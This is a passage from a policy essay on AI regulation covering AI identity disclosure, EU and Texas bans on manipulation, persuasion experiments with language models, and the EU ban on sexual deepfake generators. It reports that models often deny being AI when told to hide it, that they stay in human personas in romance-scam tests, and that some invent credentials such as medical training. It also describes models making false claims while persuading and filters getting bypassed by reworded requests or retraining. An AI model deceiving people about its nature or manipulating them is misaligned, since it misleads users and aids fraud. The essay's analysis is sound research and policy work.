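A notice on a website telling users that they are talking to an AI is lost when another company connects the same model to a telephone line. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) therefore want developers to build models that always identify themselves as AI when someone asks directly. The researchers, most of them at Britain's AI Security Institute, found that models often did so under neutral instructions. Models did so much less often when playing a role, and instructions to hide their identity could stop them almost entirely.

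A larger test from the same institute, *RealityTest* (2026), began by asking people what they would write. In 3,152 messages from 784 people in 49 countries, only about 31 per cent of the questions were direct, such as "Are you a bot?" Others asked about the speaker's life or proposed a video call, and 37 per cent didn't probe explicitly. People were less direct on dating sites, probably because the question would insult a real match.

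The researchers then put the direct questions to 17 text models in roles such as a bank's customer-service agent. The instructions did not mention disclosure. The models admitted to being AI between 8 and 92 per cent of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate, GPT-5.1 reached 86 per cent and GPT-4o only 13. Six speech models ranged from 10 to 57 per cent. The researchers counted evasive replies as failures, so the other answers were not necessarily lies. For both text and speech models, the wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model.

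In *RealityTest*, adding one instruction to conceal the AI's identity pushed even the best models below 30 per cent. The law should distinguish this behaviour from evading the question without any instruction, which *RealityTest* also measures. Uninstructed evasion is a flaw that the model's developer can fix. But a model that conceals its identity on instruction is also carrying out someone else's deception, and a rule that binds only the developer would not cover that person.

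Fraudsters would add such an instruction. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 a human persona and five plain challenges, including "Are you an AI?" The researchers put each challenge to each model 20 times, and the models stayed in character in all 300 trials. Companies have since released newer models, and *RealityTest* shows how much models can differ, so this result may be out of date. But it shows that three leading developers had not prevented the simplest form of the deception.

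A model playing a professional role can claim to be human even when nobody is planning a fraud. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) told models to act as human experts and asked how they had acquired their knowledge. Some described medical school and surgical training. A model that disclosed it was an AI under one persona did not necessarily do so under another, so an auditor who tests a model as a "financial adviser" learns little about how it would answer as a "surgeon".

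The Finnish experiment contains a small example of the same thing. When Segersven and Henttonen asked the model to write the instructions for its own role, it included a line telling the imitator to say it was human if asked.

### Four hard cases

**A role-play that the user requested.** A woman asks a chatbot to play a ship's captain in 1850, and during a storm she asks the captain whether he is a man or a ghost. If the chatbot answers "a man", it breaks the strict rule against claiming to be human, although it has deceived nobody. It still complies with Article 50 because she knew from the start that she was using an AI. Gausen and colleagues would let a system answer questions about its role in character, such as "Are you my girlfriend?", but would require the truth in reply to "Are you human?" This requirement will sometimes spoil a story, but that seems a minor drawback, because a program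 can't always tell a question within the game from a sincere one, and *RealityTest* notes that companion users may gradually lose awareness that they are talking to an AI.

**A support agent with a human name.** Calling a support agent Anna doesn't amount to claiming that it is human, since people also name ships and storms. But callers to a helpdesk may reasonably expect a person, so under Article 50 Anna must disclose that it is an AI by the first exchange. "Anna, your automated assistant" would be enough. In California, an Anna that only handles refunds would probably fall outside both laws, because it isn't selling anything and isn't a companion. Customer service is also the most common case in practice. In the survey behind *RealityTest*, 63 per cent of 503 British participants had been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, and 90 per cent of the experiences they described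 involved customer service.

**An AI-drafted letter signed by a person.** A landlord has a chatbot write to a tenant, reads the draft and signs it. According to Orrick, the guidelines require no disclosure to the recipient if a human has "properly" reviewed the text and sent it as the recipient's main correspondent. This is sensible, because a signature shows who is responsible for a letter, and secretaries have long drafted letters for others to sign. But a landlord who approves 300 letters in an hour, like the officer who approves 300 targets, has probably not reviewed them "properly", and the tenant has no way to find out. If the chatbot signs with the name of a lawyer who has never seen the letter, it impersonates a particular person, but the rule on deep fakes doesn't apply because the letter is text.

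A man asks an AI agent to book a table, and it types his name into a restaurant's web form. Because he has authorised this, the agent is no more impersonating him than a human assistant would be. If only software processes the form, the draft guidelines treat the exchange as machine-to-machine and outside Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act. If a waiter reads the request and replies, the agent should reveal that it is an AI and name the person it acts for. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* reports that, under the draft, an agent that can't predict whether it will meet a human should disclose every time. But most forms have no field for this. Many have a box marked "I am not a robot", and an agent that ticks it falsely claims to be human to a website owner who specifically wanted to know. A strict behavioural rule would stop the agent from ticking the box, but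 Article 50 gives a much less definite answer.

In the first and last cases, the strict rule is easier to test, but it prohibits the harmless captain as well as the agent that ticks the box. Rules that depend on context can allow the captain, but someone has to work out what each user knew.

### Once people know

Disclosure corrects particular false beliefs. A lonely man who learns that the woman he writes to is a program will no longer expect to meet her. A voter who sees that 500 supportive comments came from bots won't think 500 neighbours wrote them. A customer who knows that Anna is automated can ask for a person before relying on its promise. When an agent must also name whom it acts for, people know whom to hold responsible.

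Knowing that a speaker is artificial doesn't stop people from reacting to it socially. Gausen and colleagues cite research in which synthetic speech gave listeners a stronger sense of a person than text did, even when they knew the speaker was a machine. This knowledge also doesn't make people sceptical enough. Participants in Shaw and Nave's reasoning experiments had chosen to consult a chatbot and still followed most of its wrong answers. An openly artificial system can also persuade people, so a disclosure rule can't replace a rule on manipulation.

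Notices lose their effect as people get used to them, and Gausen and colleagues give this as a reason to let users ask whether they are talking to an AI instead. But most people in *RealityTest* did not ask directly, so relying on questions would leave many uninformed.

Labels may even help fraudsters, who won't use them. If honest companies label every chatbot, people may start to assume that an unlabelled correspondent is human. Jones, whose experiments showed how well models pass as human, says in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* that people should be "much less confident" that a stranger online is human. But that caution can also lead people to mistake humans for machines. In the Finnish games, a person who wrote careful standard Finnish risked being taken for the machine.

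A label is least useful to the person whose face or voice has been copied. Viewers can learn from it that the singer never sang the song or that the politician never gave the speech, but the copy still circulates and somebody else may be earning money from it. A sexual image humiliates the person it depicts whether or not viewers think it is real.

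## Manipulation of people on a large scale

Disclosure rules do little to address the wider fear that a government, company or political campaign could use AI to steer the opinions of millions of people at once. Changing people's minds is legal, and democracy depends on it. A ban on manipulation therefore has to specify which ways of changing minds it forbids, or how good a system may be at changing them.

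### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Experimenters use "persuasion" to mean changing what people believe or do by communicating with them, honestly or not. Deception means deliberately causing someone to believe something false. Manipulation is harder to define, because a manipulator doesn't have to lie, and philosophers disagree about what else makes an influence manipulative.

*Online Manipulation* (2019), an influential paper by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions. Deception is one form of manipulation, because a deceived person doesn't realise how someone else has shaped their decision.

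The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed a different account in 1996, in which a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions worse than they should be, judged by the manipulator's own standards. On this account, the attempt is manipulation whether or not the target notices it.

The two accounts disagree about some emotional but truthful appeals. Suppose a health charity wants parents to vaccinate their children against a disease that kills one child in a million. Its advertisement states the risk correctly and shows a mother grieving for her son. The charity hopes to frighten parents far more than it thinks the risk justifies. Noggle would call this manipulation, but Susser and his co-authors probably would not, because parents can see that the picture is there to frighten them.

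Now suppose the disease is common and fear is a reasonable response. The charity's software detects from a woman's messages that her nephew has just died, and sends her the advertisement that evening without telling her why. Noggle's account gives no reason to object, because the charity wants her to feel only what the facts warrant. On the other account, the charity has manipulated her by secretly exploiting her grief.

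AI makes this kind of hidden targeting easy, because a program can choose a different appeal for each person. It also makes Noggle's test harder to apply, because the test depends on what the manipulator believes. A company might train a chatbot only to get as many sign-ups as possible, and the chatbot might learn to frighten people even though nobody at the company wanted it to.

Google DeepMind's *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) adds harm to the definition. It contrasts "rational persuasion", which uses facts to help people make choices in their own interest, with "harmful manipulation", which exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses to trick people into harmful choices. Many influences fit neither category. The vaccine advertisement, for example, plays on fear to encourage a choice that is good for the child.

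### Article 5 of the AI Act, element by element

The European Union has banned some manipulation by AI since February 2025. The ban, in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, applies to anyone who markets a prohibited system, puts it into service or uses it. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break the ban into separate conditions. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that these conditions are cumulative, so a regulator has to establish every one.

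Suppose an investment firm's chatbot tells customers that an offer closes in ten minutes when it has no deadline. Several customers hurry to invest their savings and lose the money.

**Technique.** To be prohibited, the system must use subliminal techniques, which work below conscious perception, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The false deadline is deceptive. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, an explanatory passage of the Act, extends this to techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist, which might cover a chatbot that openly wears someone down. The article doesn't list particular techniques. Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann (2023), in *Regulating AI*, criticised the draft for this and for its ambiguous terms.

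**Objective or effect.** Distorting behaviour must be either the aim of the technique or its result. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a regulator can therefore act even if nobody intended to manipulate. If the firm trained its chatbot to maximise deposits and the chatbot invented the deadline, the effect alone meets this condition. The firm could still argue that the technique was not "purposefully" manipulative, and it isn't clear whether "purposefully" also modifies "deceptive".

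**Distorted behaviour.** The distortion must be material, which under the guidelines means it must go beyond "lawful persuasion", according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. A system probably stays within lawful persuasion if it is transparent, helps people give free and informed consent, and complies with other relevant laws. A chatbot that disclosed its commission, explained the risks and invited customers to think overnight would be permitted, even if it sold more investments than the dishonest one.

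**Impaired decision.** The technique must appreciably reduce people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The false deadline changed nothing for a customer who had already decided to invest. It is hard to know what any one customer would have done without the deadline, but the firm's records may show that customers who saw it invested twice as often as those who didn't.

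The decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to the person, someone else or a group, so a regulator can intervene before the harm occurs. Losing one's savings would qualify, unlike overpaying by a few euros. A chatbot that used inaudible messages to help smokers quit might meet all the other conditions and still be lawful, because quitting is good for them.

Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. It doesn't require a manipulative technique, so it could apply to a sales pitch that contains no lies but exploits people in debt. The pitch must still distort their behaviour and cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm. One example in the guidelines, Inside Privacy reports, is systems that create personalised, unpredictable rewards in addictive loops to encourage excessive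 play. According to the European Platform for Rehabilitation, the guidelines say the aim for people with disabilities is to prevent the exploitation of "cognitive and other limitations and weaknesses".

The list of vulnerabilities leaves out temporary ones. Grief alone, for example, does not qualify someone for protection, although software may be able to detect and exploit it. Cohen (2023) assessed the original proposal using Susser et al.'s definition of manipulation. She concluded that it correctly targeted hidden influence and the exploitation of vulnerabilities but was poorly designed for the threat from manipulative AI. The final text covers more situations than the proposal did, but its protection of vulnerable people still depends on why they are vulnerable.

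DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act's general exceptions, including the one for national security, also apply to both bans. An intelligence service that used AI to influence a foreign election could therefore fall outside Article 5, although large-scale political manipulation is what many supporters of a ban fear most.

### Intent in the Texas law

Texas has a narrower prohibition. Since January 2026, section 552.052 of the Texas *Business and Commerce Code* has forbidden developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" people to harm themselves, harm someone else or commit a crime.

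The section is titled "Manipulation of human behavior", but a chatbot can violate it without manipulating anyone. For example, a chatbot designed to argue openly and truthfully for burning down a laboratory would violate it. The investment chatbot would not, unless it encouraged customers to do one of the three listed things. The Texas Legislature's earlier draft had a separate section on manipulation that bypasses informed decisions, but the enacted provision omits it.

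Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot to keep teenagers talking, and it eventually encourages one of them to hurt himself. In Texas, where the rule depends on intent, the company could answer that it aimed only for longer conversations. Under Article 5, a regulator could rely on the effect, and on the boy's age as the vulnerability that the system exploited. The European rule covers more negligence but requires proof of harm or likely harm, whereas the Texas rule can apply before any conversation takes place if a company's documents reveal the forbidden aim.

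### Limits on manipulative ability

Neither law limits how persuasive a model may be. The European Union addresses this ability in the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), part of a voluntary code of practice for companies that develop general-purpose AI. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that follow the chapter must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. If a model's risk is unacceptable, they must reduce it and repeat the assessment.

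The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) quotes a definition that describes this risk as enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". The means can be persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, so the definition covers even a model that is very good at honest argument, if someone could use that model to distort beliefs. Such broad wording is easier to defend here than it would be in Article 5's prohibitions, because here it creates a duty to assess and reduce a risk.

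Testing for such a risk requires realistic situations. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the companies that signed the code discussed this at the third meeting of their taskforce with the Commission. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* mentions chatbots, other companies' applications and AI agents as settings they considered. A model may behave differently in each, and its developer doesn't control all of them.

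Google DeepMind introduced its own threshold in September 2025. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, still labels the threshold "exploratory". A model crosses it if the model can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" during its interactions, and if this would reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI.

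This threshold depends partly on the model and partly on a forecast of how many people would misuse it and how well society would resist them. The same model could therefore be below the threshold in a country with careful newspapers and above it in a country without them.

Google DeepMind could still release a model that crosses the threshold to the public, but it would first have to apply safeguards and explain in a document called a safety case why the remaining risk is acceptable. If competitors' models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards, the company may take that into account, since its own release would then add little risk. If every company reasoned this way, each could release a manipulative model because the others had. A review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, also criticises the company for relying on its own judgement with limited accountability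 to outsiders.

OpenAI has moved in the other direction, dropping persuasion from the risks its framework tracks. Its early framework listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks, alongside hacking, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, according to a copy of the text from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), updated that April, tracks three other areas of capability. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

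In effect, OpenAI replaced a capability threshold with behavioural rules and a use ban. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe suggested to Fortune (2025) that the company might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was no longer even on the list of risks for further research. His objection has some merit, because a company that doesn't measure its models' persuasive ability may not notice when its restrictions on use have become too weak.

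| Rule | Trigger | Must someone prove intent? | Must harm be likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | A manipulative or deceptive technique that distorts decisions | No, the effect is enough | Yes, and significant |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Exploiting a listed vulnerability | No, the effect is enough | Yes, and significant |
| Texas, section 552.052 | Aiming to encourage self-harm, violence or crime | Yes | No |
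| EU code of practice | A model that could enable manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers | No | The developer assesses the risk |
| Google DeepMind's threshold | Ability to change beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high | No | Yes, on a severe scale |

### How persuasive the models are

The largest experiments on political persuasion come from a group at Britain's AI Security Institute and several universities. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 76,977 British adults who each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model that tried to change their minds, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

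Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by nearly 12 points. The August 2024 version moved it by under 9, though the two were of similar size and differed mainly in how OpenAI trained them after pretraining. A conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the average shift from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Appeals to the participant's moral values did worse than a simple instruction to be persuasive. The researchers also trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 to 9 points,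 enough to match the older GPT-4o, so a limit that covered only the largest models would not apply to this small model.

The newer experiments compared AI with skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first released in June, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants were not told whether they were writing to a person or an AI. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and professional canvassers who had held about 10,000 conversations. Most of the human persuaders could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

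| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI that beat them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The researchers compared them only with AI in the same experiment, so the last figure is not exactly comparable with the others. AI also persuaded 48 per cent of the people who initially disagreed with a statement to support it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the various groups of humans.

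The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

In another experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. An AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral conversation, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 6.6 pence.

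### How long the effects last

Most of the change in opinion fades. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues again questioned 2,782 people from the newer experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. The researchers preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up, so it deserves a little more caution.

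There are other reasons not to apply the figures directly to an election. The participants were paid volunteers whose conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and many voters would not stay that long. The persuaders were strangers, and a friend or a trusted doctor might be more persuasive. The experiments used only text, and the software stopped debaters from pasting in prepared arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the number of people a message reaches varies far more than how persuasive it is, so reach may matter more than skill.

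Even so, the results change what a hybrid ban would do. The Global Call's example would prohibit systems that are demonstrably more persuasive than human experts and that someone uses to manipulate large populations. Several commercial models now appear to meet the first condition, at least in writing, so that condition excludes few of them and enforcement would depend almost entirely on proving manipulation. A developer could also easily avoid the first condition by slowing and shortening a model's replies until it was no more persuasive than a human debater, without changing the model itself. A customer with access to the model could then remove the delay.

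### Why a persuasion score does not measure manipulation

A persuasion score is the average change in opinion after a conversation, compared with a control group. Suppose two chatbots both score 12 points on a proposal to build a railway. One gives accurate estimates of the costs and benefits, while the other invents a study and tells worried parents that their children will die on the roads without the line. The score can't be used to distinguish them because it doesn't measure how a chatbot changes people's minds.

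The experiments suggest that this problem is real. In the 2025 study, fact-checking software rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate. But when the newer GPT-4o was instructed to concentrate on facts, it was more persuasive and only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. The newer experiments similarly found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. Participants' suspicion that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false. A regulator could therefore require developers to make their models more truthful without much reducing the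 models' persuasiveness, and a model that passed a test of persuasiveness might still make many false claims.

A low score doesn't show that a model is harmless either. A chatbot that threatens and flatters people without changing their opinions has still tried to manipulate them. Another might get a gambler to place one more bet even though he still believes gambling is a mistake.

According to King, Google DeepMind's researchers therefore measure both efficacy (whether the model changes beliefs or behaviour) and propensity (how often it tries manipulative tactics). They ran nine studies with over 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India, using simulated investments and choices between dietary supplements. Models used more manipulative tactics with instructions to manipulate than without them. They were least effective on health. Success in one subject didn't predict success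 in another, so a single manipulation score would be misleading even if it counted the right tactics.

Propensity is closer to what Article 5 means by a technique. Testers can count manipulative tactics in transcripts before release, provided they agree on which tactics qualify. They could easily agree that a false deadline does, but they would disagree about the grieving mother in the vaccine advertisement, as the philosophers do.

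### A small shift among ten million people

Politics poses a particular difficulty for the ban in Article 5, because small effects on many people can have large consequences. Suppose ten million people will vote in a referendum, and 49 per cent of them support a proposal. If a campaign uses deceptive chatbots to raise this to 51 per cent, it needs to change the votes of only 200,000 people to turn a defeat by 200,000 votes into a victory by the same margin.

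None of them can show that the campaign changed their vote. There are now 5.1 million supporters, of whom 4.9 million would have supported the proposal anyway. If the campaign put nobody off, the chance that it changed any particular supporter's mind is:

200,000 ÷ 5,100,000 ≈ 3.9%

A supporter who complained to a court would therefore probably be wrong about having been influenced. Even if she were right, she would have cast one vote that she might otherwise have cast differently, without losing any money or suffering any injury.

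A regulator could establish the overall effect more easily. If the campaign had chosen at random who would talk to its chatbots, comparing about 10,000 people who did with 10,000 who didn't would usually reveal a two-point difference. Campaigns often run such tests to see what works, so they may hold the best evidence themselves. Without random selection, a regulator would have to separate the chatbots' effect from that of television, the weather and the other side's campaign.

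The two points in this example differ from points in the experiments, which are steps on a scale of agreement. An average rise of two points on that scale could mean that everyone moved from 60 to 62 and nobody changed sides, or that one person in 50 moved from complete opposition to complete support. Converting the 1.9 points that remained after several months into votes would therefore require knowing who moved and how far.

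The number also falls if few people take part. If only one in a hundred of the ten million agreed to a conversation, the same two-point change among them would switch 2,000 votes. That could still decide a very close election, but it would rarely matter in a national one.

Article 5(1)(a) mentions harm to a group, so a regulator might argue that the voters as a whole were harmed. The regulator would then have to identify the harm. Most voters supported the proposal, and a tax they now want isn't obviously an injury to them. The more convincing argument is that deception deprived them of a fair vote, whichever side won. A court might accept this as significant harm, but the Act's wording doesn't settle the matter.

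### What "mass" adds

Influencing people honestly isn't manipulation, however many people it reaches. For example, a party that sends ten million voters an accurate comparison of tax plans is campaigning as it should. Manipulation is wrong even when it has only one victim, such as a widow whom a chatbot tricks out of her savings.

A law could, however, treat scale as an alternative to the individual harm that Article 5 requires. It could forbid deceptive techniques that cause someone significant harm or that are used on more than, say, a million people. The referendum campaign would then break the law without anyone having to prove which votes it changed or whether the result was bad, and the harm test would still protect the widow.

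The number would be arbitrary, like most numerical limits, and campaigns would try to stay below it. A campaign could hire 20 contractors to approach 60,000 people each, reaching 1.2 million in total. The law would therefore need to apply the limit to the total for everything done for the same client or under the same plan. Personalised conversations make such a campaign harder to discover because each voter sees only their own, whereas journalists can check a poster or television advertisement against the facts.

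The EU code's definition includes "high-stakes decision-makers", so it doesn't depend only on how many people are targeted. This makes sense, because misleading the nine members of a central bank's committee might affect more people than misleading a city. The number of people targeted matters only as a rough guide to the size of the consequences.

AI matters in large-scale manipulation mainly because it removes the need for workers. Fourteen-minute conversations with ten million people would take one canvasser about 2.3 million hours, or roughly 1,300 years of full-time work. At the £140 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid their canvassers, the conversations would cost over £320 million. A campaign with AI could hold them in a few days if enough people were willing to talk.

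Cheap persuasion might spread influence more widely, since small charities could afford it too. But Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that it could give power to the companies that build the models, because they can decide which positions the models' answers support. If the answers of a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people consult slightly favored one policy over another, they might influence opinion more than a deliberate operation would, without anyone running a campaign. A ban that applies only when someone *uses* a system to manipulate people might not cover this.

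### Free speech and limits on method

A ban on manipulation may threaten free speech more than the other bans on AI, because it could cover political argument, the speech that democracies protect most strongly. Officials who can forbid "harmful" persuasion may judge their opponents' campaigns more harmful than their own. Listeners also have an interest in hearing arguments, including emotional or machine-generated ones. The Texas Legislature tried to address this by saying that its AI law may not be read to impose a requirement that adversely affects free speech, but it left courts to decide which requirements do.

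Supporters of a ban can reply that it could restrict methods without restricting content. In 1949 the US Supreme Court upheld a city's rule against loud and raucous sound trucks. The rule applied whatever the trucks were broadcasting. Similarly, a law could forbid campaigns from inventing thousands of voters, hiding who is paying for a chatbot, or targeting people because software has detected that they are in distress. Every party could still argue for any policy. Naming these methods would also answer the complaint by Zhong and colleagues that Article 5 doesn't specify which techniques it covers.

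The reply works well for those methods but less well for deception. An official can establish that a voter doesn't exist without considering the voter's supposed opinions, but has to judge whether a claim about immigration is true before calling it deceptive. In 2012 the US Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have received military medals, so the Constitution may protect even a plain lie. Judging whether an appeal to fear is excessive would draw officials even further into politics.

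The significant-harm condition creates a similar problem. If a regulator must show that a changed election result harmed the public, it has to take a position on the result. A rule that banned a short list of methods when used above a set scale would avoid this, but it would miss any method the drafters had not thought of.

It would also leave untouched the most effective method in the experiments, which was to give people many facts and arguments very quickly. A limit on the speed or length of a chatbot's replies would apply equally to all opinions, but it would make the chatbot worse for students and patients as well as voters. A rich party could send every voter a truthful, openly labelled chatbot without breaking a ban on manipulation, however many votes this changed. People who object to that are worried about unequal power. Limits on campaign spending, which Britain and other countries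 already have, would address that worry more directly.

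## Tools that generate sexual images of real people and of children

Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned certain AI systems that generate sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent. The same article contains the ban on manipulation. Requiring labels on such sexual images would do little for the people they show. The drafters of the new ban had to decide how to treat systems that can produce these images even though nobody built them to do so.

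### From the Grok scandal to a ban

The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act did not include this ban, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. People on the social network X then began using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real people. The Independent's *What to know about UK legal changes* reported in January 2026 that within weeks they had digitally undressed women and children in thousands of images. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) later put the number in the millions.

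In mid-January xAI announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing wherever doing so is illegal. By then Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, was investigating X. The European Commission opened a similar inquiry under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (Mondaq, *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks*, 2026).

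In March the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament each added a ban to their version of the Commission's proposal. Parliament refused to compromise on the ban, according to The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*. The final version, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), became law in July and gave companies until December to comply.

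The ban's final wording probably does not cover some of the pictures that caused the outrage. One of them showed Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which summarises a Politico report. The ban covers intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, and its explanatory recital excludes realistic images of partly nude people whose intimate parts don't show. A company that offers to put real women in bikinis can therefore probably avoid violating the ban, though it may break other laws.

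### What triggers the ban

The two new entries in Article 5 look at first like capability limits. Point (ba) prohibits marketing, putting into service or using an AI system that "generates or manipulates" realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities. The ban applies unless the person has explicitly and freely consented to that particular image. Point (bb) does the same for child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material, regardless of consent.

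A further paragraph then restricts both bans to three situations:

- A provider markets a system whose intended purpose is to make such material.
- A provider markets a system that makes such material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification, and that lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse.
- A deployer, meaning someone who uses the system professionally, uses it for the purpose of making such material.

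The ability to produce the images is therefore never enough by itself to break the ban, and the recital says the ban should not stop providers from developing that ability. A provider can break the ban before anyone has made an image, while a deployer who generates one by accident does not break it. A lack of safeguards matters only if the system could foreseeably produce the images.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament and one of the ban's architects, told Entrevue that he wanted to "tackle the technology behind it and ban it". By contrast, Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority said the rules concern a system's intended purpose and use rather than the technology, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026). Berdaï's account fits the rules for deployers and for purpose-built apps, but a regulator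 must examine the technology to decide whether a general system has adequate safeguards.

Among users, the new ban covers only those who use AI professionally, so it probably doesn't cover pupils who photograph a schoolgirl, run the picture through a free image generator and share the result in a class chat. *Deepfake-Verbot ab 2026*, a German magazine article, describes this hypothetical case and predicts that the ban will cover it. But the pupils, like the teenager who fakes a teacher's voice, aren't using AI professionally. The generator's provider might be in breach, but a prosecutor would need some other law to charge the pupils.

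### The wording applied to three systems

An app sold for undressing people in photographs is the easiest case, because its intended purpose is forbidden and under the AI Act a regulator can establish that purpose from the provider's advertising. The provider might rename the app a "virtual fitting room", much as an arms manufacturer can describe a blinding laser as a device for jamming optics. The new name would help the provider less than the description helps the manufacturer, because the regulator could then rely on the rule about foreseeable images and missing safeguards.

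An identical app is lawful if it is for adults who want such pictures of themselves. Under the recital, it should have reliable means of collecting and demonstrating the consent of the person depicted. A checkbox where the user declares that this person agreed would probably not be enough.

A general image model with weak filters has no forbidden purpose, so whether the prohibition applies depends on foreseeability and safeguards. The requirement that the outcome be reproducible protects a provider whose system produced one image that nobody can obtain again. If users can get such images repeatedly by rewording a request, the outcome is both foreseeable and reproducible. Either the provider must then show that its safeguards were reasonable, or the regulator must show that they were not, and the text doesn't clearly settle which. A provider is in a much worse position if it heard of a successful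 workaround and did nothing than if it never heard of it.

The definition is hardest to apply to an openly released model that a third party retrains. Suppose a company trains an image model to refuse these requests, then releases it for anyone to download. A stranger retrains a copy to specialise in fulfilling them and posts it online.

The stranger's version has a forbidden purpose, and the AI Act's open-source exemption does not apply to the bans in Article 5. If he supplies it as part of a business, even free of charge, he is a provider and has broken the ban. A hobbyist could argue that he hasn't placed anything on the market, because the Act defines placing on the market as supply in the course of a commercial activity.

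Whether the original company is also responsible depends on whether the retraining was a "significant technical modification", which could refer to effort or to effect. Retraining a model for one kind of image may take little time and money, yet completely change what the model will produce. If significance is judged by effort, the change was minor and the company must answer for its safeguards. Judging by effect would make any removal of the safeguards significant, so the company would not be responsible even if anyone could remove them in minutes.

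Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2025) explains that, under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model is expected to become its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. That test concerns other duties, and it would work badly here. Retraining a model to make abusive images takes far less computing power than that, so it would almost never count as a significant modification, and the original company would have to defend its safeguards after nearly every abusive copy. A better test would be whether an ordinary user could make the change without expert help.

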